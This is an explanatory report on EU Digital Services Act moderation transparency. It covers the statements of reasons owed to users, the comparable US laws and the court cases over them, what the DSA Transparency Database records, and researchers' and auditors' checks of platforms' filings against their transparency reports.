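On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding. In European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, it gives the company four months to carry them out, which means by the end of March 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) lists the changes:

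- People appealing a decision will get a text box for their reasons and can attach up to three files.
- People reporting illegal content will reach the form within two clicks, where they previously needed 11 to 20.
- Meta will fill in the web address and the name of a signed-in user.
- People will choose a common category, such as fraud, and will no longer have to supply a legal explanation.
- Meta will separate reports of illegal content from reports under its own rules, and will remove prompts urging people to consult a lawyer first.

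Our author could now attach the announcement and a photo of the batch number on the box, but it isn't clear whether anybody will look at them. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, quotes Martha Dimitratou of the campaign group Repro Uncensored, which recorded more than 700 reports of online censorship in Europe this year. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and what part software will play, and wants the Commission to press Meta to set clear deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. These demands are reasonable, since a better form is of little use if the same classifier processes it. Article 20 already forbids fully automated decisions on complaints, but an outsider can't easily check how long a reviewer spent on one.

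Meta avoided a fine, but the Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta fully compliant. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned X's paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not Article 17. The Commission may still test Article 17 in the rest of the Meta investigation. Leerssen noted in 2024 that the inquiry into the demotion of political content included that article, and the Commission is still investigating the visibility of such content.

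### ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and the games service Roblox as very large online platforms. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* counts 28 companies with such designations. The extra duties start four months after designation, in December 2026, and include yearly risk assessments, outside audits and direct supervision by the Commission.

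Reddit and Roblox already had to send statements of reasons. The designation means that the Commission can now investigate them if they don't, and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. On Reddit, volunteers remove many posts under rules that each forum writes for itself, but Article 17 places the duty on the provider and refers to the provider's terms. Reddit could argue that a forum's ban on blurry photos isn't part of Reddit's terms, while a user could answer that Reddit requires people to follow forum rules and supplies the removal button. If regulators sided with Reddit, many posts there could still be replaced with an unexplained "[removed]".

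ChatGPT's new label doesn't by itself create a duty to give reasons. Article 17 applies to hosting services and protects people who provided the content that a service restricts. Someone who asks ChatGPT about blood-pressure tablets and gets an evasive reply hasn't had her own content restricted. A news site that ChatGPT stops citing has a better argument, but it would first have to show that the search function counts as hosting and that OpenAI restricted the site for breaching its terms. Article 17 more easily covers material that users upload or publish through the service.

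### Texas and Florida

In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws that also require large platforms to explain individual decisions. The laws' sponsors accused the platforms of suppressing conservatives. Both laws limit what platforms may remove, whereas the DSA largely leaves that to the platforms' own terms.

| | EU, Article 17 | Texas, House Bill 20 | Florida, Senate Bill 7072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | All hosting services | Platforms with over 50 million monthly US users | Platforms with over $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users |
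| Which actions | Removal, demotion, lost payments, suspension | Removal | Removal, shadowbanning, account bans, edits, added labels |
| What the notice says | The items listed above | The reason | A "thorough rationale" and how the platform found the content, including its algorithms |
| When | By the start of the restriction | At the time of removal | Within seven days |
| Main exceptions | Commercial spam, no contact details, official orders | User unreachable, ongoing police investigation | Obscene material |
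| What the user can do | Complain, use a dispute body, sue | Appeal, with an answer in 14 days excluding weekends | Sue for up to $100,000 per proven claim |

Florida's law has the broadest scope and requires the most detail. Because it covers edits, it would require a notice if a platform softened the wording of the recall comment, a case that Article 17 doesn't clearly mention. It would also require an explanation of the algorithm that flagged the comment, which could give a seller of fake cures useful information. The notice rule in the Texas law wouldn't help an author whose comment the platform only demoted.

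### The burden argument

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both laws under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. It argued that choosing what to publish is speech, and that a state burdens that speech when it makes a publisher justify each choice. A newspaper that had to explain every rejection in a letter might reject fewer articles, or print only what it could most easily defend.

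American courts let states require some factual disclosures. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, the Supreme Court accepted such rules unless they are unjustified or so burdensome that they discourage protected speech. The two states relied on this test, and the federal appeals courts disagreed about how it applied.

In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, ruled that the state's explanation duty was probably unconstitutional. It pointed out that YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter of 2021, and that platforms would risk large damages over vague words such as "thorough". It let most of Florida's general disclosure rules stand, including the duty to publish moderation standards, because platforms don't have to meet those separately for every post.

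A rough calculation supports this argument. A billion comments a quarter is about 11 million a day. If a person took three minutes to explain each removal, YouTube would need almost 69,000 people working eight-hour shifts daily. Software could send the notices instead, but if users proved that one notice in a million was not thorough enough, damages could reach $100 million a quarter. A cautious company might well remove fewer abusive comments as a result.

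Four months later the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, upheld that state's law. It noted that the big platforms already notified users and heard appeals for much of what they removed, and found that the platforms had not shown why extending those systems would deter them from moderating. The Texas duty is also much lighter, since a platform need only give a reason and offer an appeal. The two rulings therefore conflict less over notices than over the Fifth Circuit's view that moderation is not speech at all.

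The Supreme Court took both cases and agreed to consider the explanation duties specifically. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided on 1 July 2024, it threw out both rulings without deciding whether those duties are constitutional. Because NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole, the Court said the lower courts should have compared all the laws' constitutional applications with all their unconstitutional ones, but they had concentrated on Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds. The laws might also cover private messages, email or online marketplaces, where the burden of explaining a decision could be different.

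The justices told the lower courts to ask, for each kind of service covered, whether the required explanations unduly burden expression. A majority also wrote that selecting and ordering posts in a feed is protected speech, which undercut the Fifth Circuit's reasoning. The appeals courts then sent the cases back to trial judges (the Fifth Circuit did so in November 2024) so the parties could gather evidence about how the laws would work in practice. There is little such evidence from either law so far. The Texas law was in force for about three weeks in May 2022 before the Supreme Court blocked it again.

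The volume of filings in the EU database suggests that software can produce short, standard explanations in enormous numbers, which weakens the cost argument against a law like Texas's. The filings do little to weaken that argument against Florida's law, because a form with a few fixed fields does not give the thorough account of an algorithm that Florida requires, and no EU user can collect $100,000 when the form is vague.

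The American courts also need to know whether requiring platforms to explain more leads them to moderate less. The European totals can't show this because they count removals under the duty to give reasons, with no comparison group of platforms not subject to it. A better test would follow a platform that introduced notices in the EU on a known date but not elsewhere, and compare how much of the same kind of content it removed in both places before and after that date.

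## What the EU database of moderation decisions contains

When a platform removes the recall comment in the EU, it sends the author a statement of reasons and must file a copy in the DSA Transparency Database under Article 24(5) of the DSA. Anyone can search the database, but the author would struggle to recognise her own removal there.

### From a decision to a public record

Fewer services have to file their decisions with the Commission than have to explain them to users. The filing duty applies to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' material to the public, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores. A cloud storage company that blocks a customer's file must tell the customer why, but it does not have to file anything with the Commission.

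Large platforms file statements through an automatic connection to the Commission's computers and can send up to 100 at a time. The public copy omits personal data, the moderated content and the author's options for appeal, which matter only to the author, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The record becomes public the day after the platform files it.

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) studied 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023, two months after the database opened. Platforms took an average of 9.6 days to file a decision on content that users had posted since the opening.

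The public record may also differ from the message the author received. A platform could send its users careful explanations but file a stock sentence in the database, or do the opposite. An outsider couldn't tell, because the record contains no username and no link to the item. The platform can match the record to the message using the reference number it attaches to each record, but the author can do so only if the platform gives her that number.

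GFF, a German civil-rights organisation, complained to the Irish regulator that TikTok's explanations were too vague. Its *Complaint against TikTok Technology Limited* includes messages to users about restricted videos and suspended accounts, as well as database records. GFF chose these examples to support its case, so they can't show how common vague messages are.

Records stay searchable for 180 days. The Commission keeps the daily download files for 540 days before archiving them, and publishes totals for five years. The recall comment's record would drop out of the search around 10 November, a few days before the end of the minimum six months the author has to complain.

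### The 35 fields

The European Commission's *API and Schema*, a technical guide for platforms, sets out the 35 fields of a statement. Platforms must always fill in eleven of them:

- the facts behind the decision, and whether it rests on the law or on the platform's terms
- the category of violation and the type of content
- the date of posting, the date of the decision and the countries affected
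- what prompted the decision, whether software found the content and whether software decided
- the platform's reference number

Another eleven fields depend on the answers in other fields. A platform must enter at least one restriction on visibility, payments, the service or the account. It must also name the law or contract term it relied on and explain the breach. The remaining thirteen fields are optional, including the language of the content, a link to the rule, and keywords that narrow down the category.

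For the category, platforms choose one of seventeen values, according to *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, a study from October 2026. Fourteen name a kind of harm:

- animal welfare
- consumer information infringements
- cyber violence
- cyber violence against women
- data protection and privacy violations
- illegal or harmful speech
- intellectual property infringements
- negative effects on civic discourse or elections
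- protection of minors
- risk for public security
- scams and fraud
- self-harm
- unsafe or prohibited products
- violence

The other three categories are catch-alls for any other violation of the provider's terms, reports that didn't specify what was illegal, and anything no other category captures.

The Commission revised the list on 1 July 2025 to match the new common format for transparency reports. It added consumer information and the two kinds of cyber violence, and dropped separate categories for pornography and non-consensual behaviour. It also renamed the main catch-all from "scope of platform service" to "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Older records keep their old labels, so in data covering several years, pornography removals will appear to stop in the summer of 2025 even if platforms removed just as much.

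The new name is clearer, but the category is just as broad. In *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), the American technology think tank ITIF had asked for specific categories to replace it. ITIF also objects that "illegal or harmful speech" mixes crimes with speech that is lawful but unwelcome, and the Commission has kept that category. Outsiders also cannot tell from the database whether a platform removed a post worldwide or only in Europe, because the territory field accepts only countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

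### The recall comment as a record

On 18 May 2026 TikTok's software removed a video the day its author posted it. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) gives the contractual ground as "Misinformation" and the category as negative effects on civic discourse or elections. The explanation is a general paragraph about hoaxes, misleading AI-generated content and conspiracy theories, so a reader can't tell which of these the video contained or what it was about.

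If the platform in the recall case filed in the same style, its record would look like this:

| Field | Must the platform fill it in? | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Yes, at least one | Removal of content |
| Facts and circumstances | Yes, up to 5,000 characters | "We took this decision after our own investigation." |
| Ground | Yes | Incompatible with the platform's terms |
| Contract term | Yes, for this ground | Medical misinformation |
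| Explanation | Yes, for this ground | A paragraph about the harm that false health claims can do |
| Category | Yes | Other violation of provider's terms and conditions |
| Keywords | No | Blank |
| Type and language of content | Type only | Text; language blank |
| Posted and removed | Yes | 14 May; 14 May |
| Territory | Yes | All EEA countries |
| Source | Yes | Own voluntary initiative |
| Found by software, decided by software | Yes | Yes; fully automated |
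| Reference number | Yes | A code that only the platform can match to the comment |

Even if every entry were true, the record would omit the recall, the batch number, the video and the words that triggered the classifier. It also has no field for the result of an appeal. If the platform restored the comment three days later, an auditor would find the same record as if it had upheld the removal.

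Choosing the category is partly guesswork, because none of the seventeen values concerns health. The platform could reasonably choose the catch-all, follow TikTok and choose civic discourse, or choose unsafe products because the comment is about contaminated tablets. The optional keyword "Risk for public health" would fit. An auditor counting health removals has to guess which categories each company uses or search the text of the contract term.

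Software could catch some errors in these records, but evidently doesn't catch them all. In another *Statement of reason details* (2026), filed about a minute after the misinformation record, TikTok wrote that it had removed a piece of text in response to a report. It entered "Own voluntary initiative" in the source field, although the form offers "Other type of notification". Anyone using the source field to count removals prompted by user reports would miss this one.

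### Billions of records, mostly about shopping

The European Commission's search page counts the statements filed over the previous six months. The count was 2.42 billion on 23 June 2026 and 3.40 billion on 1 August, and it had reached 3.80 billion by September. Between June and August, platforms must have filed about 25 million more statements a day than they had in the weeks that dropped out of the count.

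Most of the records have nothing to do with anyone's opinions. Google Shopping, which displays products from online shops, filed 52.2% of the statements that Kaushal and colleagues studied. TikTok filed 17.1%, Amazon 10.8% and Facebook 9.8%. Google Shopping's most common ground, at 37%, was promotional text laid over a product image.

Google Shopping still files the large majority of all statements, almost all of them about product listings that it removed as out of scope, according to Maynard's analysis of the European Commission's combined monthly figures in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*. Maynard warns that almost any total across platforms mainly measures Google Shopping. Google Shopping also filed most of the fifty consecutive entries on one page of the Commission's *Search “Statements of reasons”* for 1 August, and nearly all of its entries were in the catch-all category.

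ITIF's analysis shows how these totals can mislead. It found that on a single day, 31 July 2024, platforms disabled content more often than they removed it. Because a platform can disable content in one country and leave it up elsewhere, ITIF called this a promising sign that social media companies might not apply EU rules worldwide. But in the November 2023 data, Google Shopping accounted for 84% of disabled content and Amazon for 14%, so ITIF had probably measured how shops handle listings. When ITIF looked only at illegal or harmful speech, platforms overwhelmingly removed the content.

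Comparisons between social networks can also mislead. For *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) collected 439 million statements from eight networks between September 2023 and January 2024. TikTok and X each had roughly 125 million monthly users in the EU, but TikTok filed 235 million statements and X filed 608,000. TikTok may have moderated far more, or X may have left many decisions out. X's filings conflict with its own transparency reports, so omissions explain at least part of the gap.

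The Commission's figure of 43% fully automated decisions needs the same caution. It combines decisions by online shops that check millions of product images with decisions by social networks that judge users' arguments, and a change in one marketplace's catalogue could raise or lower it.

### What the records show about reach, speed and territory

Platforms rarely label a restriction as a demotion in the database. In the November 2023 sample, they used that label for only 0.08% of visibility restrictions, all of them on Facebook and Instagram. Another 8% were "other" restrictions, which platforms describe in their own words. Half of these descriptions read "Video not eligible for recommendation in the For You feed", and 38% read "Limited distribution". Most of the rest concerned live videos that TikTok had stopped recommending. All of these restrictions reduce how many people see a post,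 so an auditor who counted only the demotion label would miss about 99% of the cases.

Papaevangelou and Votta found that platforms applied 99.13% of decisions uniformly across the EU or the EEA, and that only TikTok, YouTube and X varied meaningfully between countries. But the field that lists the countries may often hold a software default. Half of all statements listed every EEA country except Iceland, and TikTok's records from May 2026 still leave Iceland out. It seems unlikely that TikTok considered Iceland separately each time.

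Decisions involving automated detection were faster than those where people found the content, which more often covered a single country. For TikTok in France, where manual detection was common, the median delay was more than 30 days. People tend to get the harder cases, including complaints under one country's law, so the figures don't measure how much time automation saves on similar cases. Papaevangelou and Votta also couldn't check whether moderation was slower or less accurate in smaller languages, because none of the eight networks reported the language of the content.

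In the longest of these studies, *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025) examined whether platforms moderated differently around the June 2024 European Parliament elections. They analysed 1.58 billion statements that the same eight networks filed between March and October 2024 and found no general change in the number or timing of decisions.

The researchers then looked at sudden spikes in moderation decisions. On 10 May TikTok suspended a large number of accounts, but its explanations were too general to show whether the suspensions were related to the elections. On 11 September LinkedIn acted against a batch of comments, most of them about 45 days old, and filed them as election misinformation. This was the only spike the researchers could confidently connect to the elections, because LinkedIn had chosen a specific category. The lack of change elsewhere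 is therefore weak evidence that platforms took no special measures, since vague records would look the same whether or not they had.

The data also contained mistakes. On 10 May TikTok filed more than 12,000 statements that recorded it moderating content before the user had posted it. These were about 0.1% of its filings that day, but they could easily make up a much larger share of a filtered sample. Facebook and Pinterest had some duplicate records. X reported that it had acted on every item the day it appeared, almost always without software, though its targets were mostly synthetic media such as deepfakes. Shahi and colleagues consider this implausible because people can't easily find deepfakes that quickly by hand.

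### Why the reasons are so general

Almost all statements are based on the platform's own terms. The share was 99.8% in November 2023 and, according to the European Commission, 99% in the first half of 2025. The high share has ordinary explanations. Terms usually cover much of what the law forbids, as well as a great deal that it allows, such as nudity. A company can also apply one set of terms across the EU, while laws on speech differ between countries.

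Many platforms cite their terms without being specific, though they could do both. In the November 2023 data, Facebook cited section 3.2 of its terms of service as the contractual ground for every violation. In the required field for the facts of the case, Facebook and Instagram each used only two sentences, which stated that the content or the account had violated the terms. Google Shopping used one template in 99.5% of its statements. In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok wrote that it had acted on its "own-initiative investigations".

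Scale partly explains this. Software files these records and can easily paste in a fixed sentence, whereas describing each post would take more work and might disclose personal data. But a reason can be specific without identifying anyone. AliExpress told one seller that they had selected the wrong brand name for a product, and another that a product looked too much like an existing logo.

It isn't clear how specific the law requires platforms to be. Kaushal and colleagues left open whether the templates are "clear and specific" enough for Article 17. GFF argues that standard text can't satisfy it, because the reasons must address the individual case. Its complaint quotes three sentences in which TikTok describes how it enforces its rules and uses software. The explanation in TikTok's misinformation record from May 2026 ends with the same three sentences.

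The optional fields have added little detail because TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn left all of them blank in the statements that Shahi and colleagues analysed, and the other four networks rarely used any. The old catch-all category accounted for an average of 42.68% of the networks' statements in the database's first 100 days and 41.04% in the last 100 days of the study.

The 99.8% is the share of statements that give "terms" as the ground, while this figure is the share in the catch-all category. A platform that removes a threat under its own rules can enter "terms" as the ground and "violence" as the category, so the statement counts only towards the 99.8%. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* wrongly treats 99.8% as the share of the catch-all category, which makes the reporting look worse than it is.

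### Do the categories fit the platforms' rules?

Platforms may choose the catch-all because the other categories don't suit their rules. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* tests this by comparing the categories with what platforms' policies forbid. The study collected 447 English policy documents from 31 of the largest services and split them into passages of up to 8,000 characters. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then assigned categories to each passage, using descriptions of all seventeen and twenty worked examples. It had to quote the words that justified each choice.

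Of the model's 6,225 assignments, 1,330 (21.4%) went to the main catch-all category, more than to any category that names a harm. The model often assigned it to the same passage as a specific category, such as scams (352 times) or intellectual property (313 times).

These counts are rough. One of the researchers, who has no legal training, labelled 75 passages without seeing the model's answers. No second reader checked the labels, which may contain mistakes. For the fourteen specific categories, the researcher agreed with about three in ten of the categories the model assigned (a precision of 0.298), and the model found only 42.5% of those the researcher had assigned. For the main catch-all category, precision was only 0.12. The model was better at deciding whether a passage concerned any category. It flagged all 37 passages that the researcher had assigned a category, but also 23 others.

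The Commission's own list is stronger evidence that the categories overlap, and anyone can check it without a model. The keywords under the main catch-all include adult sexual material, nudity, age restrictions and goods that the platform doesn't allow. Some of these also fit other categories, such as protection of minors and prohibited products. Any harmful post that breaks a platform's rules also violates its terms. A moderator who removes an advert for a banned product could truthfully choose either prohibited products or the catch-all.

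Many rules also have nothing to do with harm. A marketplace may require sellers to prove their identity, and an app store may restrict who can open a developer account, but no specific category covers breaches of such rules. The model matched Wikipedia's policies to only two of the fourteen specific categories. Google Shopping's ban on text over images doesn't fit a specific category either. As a result, much of the catch-all's enormous volume may consist of correctly labelled breaches of shopping rules.

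The companies' own decisions clearly matter as well as the categories. Between the two periods that Shahi and colleagues compared, YouTube and Snapchat sharply reduced their use of the catch-all, while Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X increased theirs, even though all six had the same list to choose from. The mapping study could not measure how much these decisions matter, because it examined written policies and not the statements that platforms filed.

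Its researchers suggest a new required field for the type of rule, such as harm, commerce, procedure or eligibility. Platforms would then choose a harm category only when harm was at issue, which would separate the image overlays from the threats. The researchers also want platforms to fill in the keywords, which are now optional.

Making keywords mandatory would help more in the recall case. If platforms had to add "Risk for public health" where it applied, an auditor could count those removals by day and notice a jump on 14 May. The auditor still couldn't read the comments, but could cite the date, platform and rule when requesting the underlying data.

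## Checking platforms' records against each other

An auditor can't tell from the EU database alone whether a platform has left decisions out. If the platform removed the recall comment without filing a statement of reasons, a search for 14 May would return one record fewer, with no sign that one was missing. But very large platforms must also publish moderation totals in transparency reports twice a year. Both sources describe the same decisions, so an auditor can compare the number of statements in the database with the total in the report.

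Checking platforms' records became much easier once platforms adopted the common format of July 2025, which is machine-readable and uses the same half-year periods for all of them. They published the first reports in that format in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. If two totals from the same platform disagree, at least one is wrong or the platform counted different things. Matching totals may also be wrong, because the platform may draw both from the same faulty internal records.

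### Two counts of the same decisions

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, from May 2026, three researchers compared the two sources for eight social networks. They collected all 630.27 million statements that the networks filed in the second half of 2025. Most concern own-initiative actions, which a platform takes under its own terms without anyone reporting the content. YouTube filed 0.17 million statements for such actions on users' content, but gave a total of 29.95 million in its report. The researchers measured the gap with a logarithm:

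gap = ln(actions in the report ÷ statements in the database)

The gap is the natural logarithm of the number of actions in the report divided by the number in the database. It is 0 when the two sources agree, +0.69 when the report lists twice as many actions as the database, and −0.69 when it lists half as many, so errors in either direction count equally. For YouTube, the rounded figures give 29.95 ÷ 0.17, or about 176, and a gap of about 5.17. The researchers got 5.186 from the exact counts.

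| Platform | Statements in database (millions) | Actions in report (millions) | Gap | Database score | Report score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | −0.07 | 4.29 | 4.67 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | +0.05 | 4.29 | 4.67 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | +0.09 | 3.43 | 4.17 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | +0.43 | 3.57 | 4.00 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | +3.30 | 4.29 | 3.67 |
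| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | +3.36 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 | 29.95 | +5.19 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| YouTube, ads | 48.98 | 48.25 | −0.02 | As above | As above |
| X | None | 20.87 | – | 1.00 | 4.67 |

Reported actions and filed statements agreed to within 10% for Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's advertising business, but not for YouTube's decisions on users' content. Statements filed under the wrong heading can't explain that gap, because YouTube reported 78.2 million own-initiative actions in all, counting ads, but filed only 51.88 million statements of every kind. Even if every statement matched a reported action, about 26 million actions would have no statement.

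TikTok's gap of +0.43 amounts to almost 90 million actions, three times as many as YouTube's. Late filing may account for part of it. TikTok typically filed a statement 17.6 days after the decision. At its reported pace of 1.4 million actions a day, that delay could push about 25 million statements into the next half-year.

The researchers also compared decisions that began with a notice, meaning a report from someone who considers the content illegal. X listed 388,095 such actions in its report but labelled no statements in the database that way. Snapchat filed 1,755,538 such statements in the database but listed 2,961 actions in its report. Snapchat may label ordinary complaints from its app as legal notices when it files statements but not when it compiles its report. YouTube reported 84 actions prompted by trusted flaggers, organisations whose notices get priority under the DSA, but filed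 one statement for them.

The scores in the table rate timeliness, consistency, completeness and formatting from 1 to 5. The researchers gave completeness the most weight because nobody can reconstruct missing information later. The scores depend on judgement, so the counts are a better guide. YouTube, for example, scored 4 for the consistency of its database records despite having the largest measured gap.

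### Late filings and empty weeks

Platforms must file statements "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat filed theirs on the day of the decision, and YouTube generally took a day. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was 30.9 days. At that pace, the record of a comment removed on 14 May would reach the database in mid-June, and an auditor watching for a sudden jump in health removals would see it about a month late.

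TikTok filed nothing on 36 days. Pinterest went 16 days without filing in October, then caught up within a week. Facebook and Instagram both stopped filing for two days at the end of July, probably because they share a filing system. An auditor could easily mistake the apparent fall in removals during any of these gaps for a change in moderation.

### What platforms claim about their software

In late 2025 X still marked nearly all its statements as involving no software. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated. If they still file this way, the Commission's figure of 43% fully automated decisions is too low, since it relies on the platforms' own labels.

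To compare the share of own-initiative decisions that involved software in each source, the researchers used a measure called Cohen's h:

h = |2 × arcsin(√p) − 2 × arcsin(√q)|

Here p and q are the shares in the report and the database, and h runs from 0 when they are equal to about 3.14 when one is 0% and the other 100%. For YouTube's ads, where the counts match almost perfectly, h was 1.5, which is the difference between 95% and 31%, for example. Pinterest had the largest difference, and it too claimed far more automation in its report than in the database.

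Large platforms must also report how well their software performs in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content.

Most platforms reported accuracy, the share of all items their software classified correctly, of 90% or more. Software can score that high while missing nearly every violation. For users' content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.92%, a precision of 86.35% and a recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the software caught) of 0.15%. These figures are consistent if about 1.1% of the items broke a rule. Among a million items, there would then be about 10,800 violations. The software would catch about 16 of them and wrongly flag about three other items. It would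 still classify almost 99% of the items correctly, because almost 99% broke no rule and it would flag almost nothing.

For ads, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96%. It may have calculated its figure for users' content differently, for instance by counting only the rare cases in which software acts alone. Facebook reported a recall of 52%, which means its software missed almost half of the violations.

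### What changed after the first audit

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed 353.12 million statements that the same eight networks filed in the database's first 100 days, from September 2023, and compared them by hand with the platforms' reports. Their comparison provides a baseline, but it was rougher than the later one because the reports and the statements covered different periods. TikTok's report, for example, covered only September 2023.

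Some problems had shrunk by late 2025. In 2023 TikTok reported that software removed 45% of the content it took down (excluding ads), but the figure in its statements was 95%. Two years later the two figures were fairly close. Snapchat had filed hundreds of statements crediting trusted flaggers before any EU country appointed one, apparently because it ran its own programme with the same name. In the second half of 2025 it filed 390 such statements and reported 407 actions.

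TikTok at first filed on the day of each decision, but its average delay had risen to eight days by the end of the first 100 days. X started late but filed on the same day once it had caught up. Pinterest, which Trujillo and colleagues had found the most consistent of the eight platforms, later had the widest gap on automation.

In 2023, Facebook and Instagram avoided the "fully automated" label, though Meta reported automatically removing 94% of offending content on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Meta uses people to check the accuracy of its software, which may be why it calls these decisions partly automated. Trujillo and colleagues disagree with that label because no person takes part in the individual decisions.

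X changed least. In 2023 it reported 2.05 million actions over 54 days, with three-quarters of its account decisions automated. It then filed 466,400 statements over 100 days. It marked none of them as automated, and 99.8% were about synthetic media. In late 2025 nearly all of its 218,000 statements were still about synthetic media.

### An election that left little trace

Auditors can also compare the database with outside events. Before the European Parliament elections of 6–9 June 2024, platforms claimed in their yearly risk assessments to have prepared extra monitoring, dedicated teams or new automated tools. If so, the database might show extra removals or faster decisions. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in *When Transparency Falls Short*, which extends the same group's analysis of 1.58 billion statements.

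They split March to October 2024 into 97 days before the vote, 38 days between the vote and the European Parliament's election of the Commission president on 18 July, and 105 days afterwards. For each platform they separated the long-term trend in daily totals from weekly cycles and random noise, and then measured how far the trend stood out from the noise:

trend strength = 1 − variance(noise) ÷ variance(trend + noise)

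A value near 1 means a steady change, while a value near 0 means daily fluctuations outweigh any trend. The trend in the number of statements became steeper after the vote for all but two of the platforms, but the changes were small and only some were steady.

Several platforms took longer to act in late August and early September. To test whether they had put off election cases until after the summer, the researchers plotted the date of each decision against the date when the user had posted the content. Postponed cases would have appeared as a cluster of September decisions about posts from June and July. LinkedIn's September batch of comments was the only such cluster they found.

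They then looked for dates when a platform's numbers shifted abruptly, and for news on or just before those dates. Five platforms' numbers shifted on 29 June, which they linked to new EU sanctions against Belarus, and three platforms' numbers shifted on 19 July, which they linked to a worldwide computer outage. These links are weak, because some important event happens shortly before almost any date. The European Parliament elected the Commission president on 18 July, for example, so the same method could have linked the 19 July shift to the elections.

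The lack of a clear signal is hard to interpret, and vague records are only one reason. Platforms may have done nothing new, although other monitoring after the vote found that disinformation had continued to spread. They may have relied on measures that produce no statements, such as keeping political content out of recommendations in advance, or they may have removed election posts without filing statements.

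A response could also be too small to see in the totals. TikTok filed an average of 2.6 million statements a day during those eight months, so removing an extra 20,000 election posts every day would have raised its total by less than 1%, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. The platforms' election measures therefore remain unconfirmed, and a regulator that wants to check them would have to ask the platforms for the decisions themselves.

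### What independent auditors concluded

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors can examine internal documents and systems that outsiders never see. For each obligation, they rate the platform's compliance as positive, positive with comments, or negative. The accounting firm KPMG compared 23 of these audits in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

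Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, but one negative conclusion is enough to make the whole opinion negative. Only 6% of the conclusions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% the year before. For the basic duty to send users statements of reasons (Article 17(1)), negative conclusions fell from 26% to 5%, or from about five services to one. For the duty to file statements in the database (Article 24(5)), they fell from 26% to 14%.

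The auditors still found that many statements lacked legal references or information about automation or how to appeal, and that some came late or not at all. Some platforms monitored only part of the process that sends statements to the database, so they filed some statements twice and others never. Comparing the totals also suggests that filings are missing, so the two methods support each other on this point.

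BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), which covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, gives X a positive conclusion on the content and delivery of statements of reasons under Article 17. BDO asked staff about the process, read the procedures, inspected the templates and how X's system selects them, and examined a notice that X had sent to a user. None of the steps the report lists for Article 17 compares the number of restrictions with the number of statements. Inspecting templates can show that X designed suitable notices, but not that every affected user received one. In the Mekić case, X couldn't prove that its message had arrived.

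KPMG reports that X also received no negative conclusion on any single obligation, so BDO must have accepted X's filings under Article 24(5), possibly with comments. Yet Tessa and colleagues found that X labelled 99% of its statements as purely manual from late July to October 2024, a period that overlaps with the audit. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because it could not assess ten provisions that the Commission was investigating.

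Platforms choose their auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. In the first round of audits, X was the only company to receive negative opinions on how it assessed and reduced the risks its service creates. It then replaced its auditor, FTI, while the other platforms kept theirs, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X may have had other reasons for the change, but its next auditor would have known that FTI was replaced after giving negative opinions.

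A critical audit opinion doesn't necessarily change a platform's behaviour. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for a second year after Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). A favourable opinion doesn't bind the European Commission. X had cited an independent audit's conclusions to defend its advertising archive, but the Commission still found a breach (European Commission, 2026).

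In its 2026 risk assessment, TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026. Yet in the second half of 2025 it never used the database's "synthetic media" content type. A label alone doesn't require a statement, but TikTok surely removed some AI-generated videos in those six months. It probably filed them as videos, so an auditor who searched that period's records for deepfakes by content type would find none.

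### Access to internal data

The best check would start from a platform's internal records. A researcher could draw 1,000 removals at random and look for the statement matching each one. If 940 had a match, the researcher could estimate that the platform files statements for about 94% of its removals, give or take 1.5 percentage points. The researcher could also read the removed posts and judge whether the stated reasons fit. This check still relies on the platform to supply a full list of removals, and proving that a log omits nothing is a separate problem.

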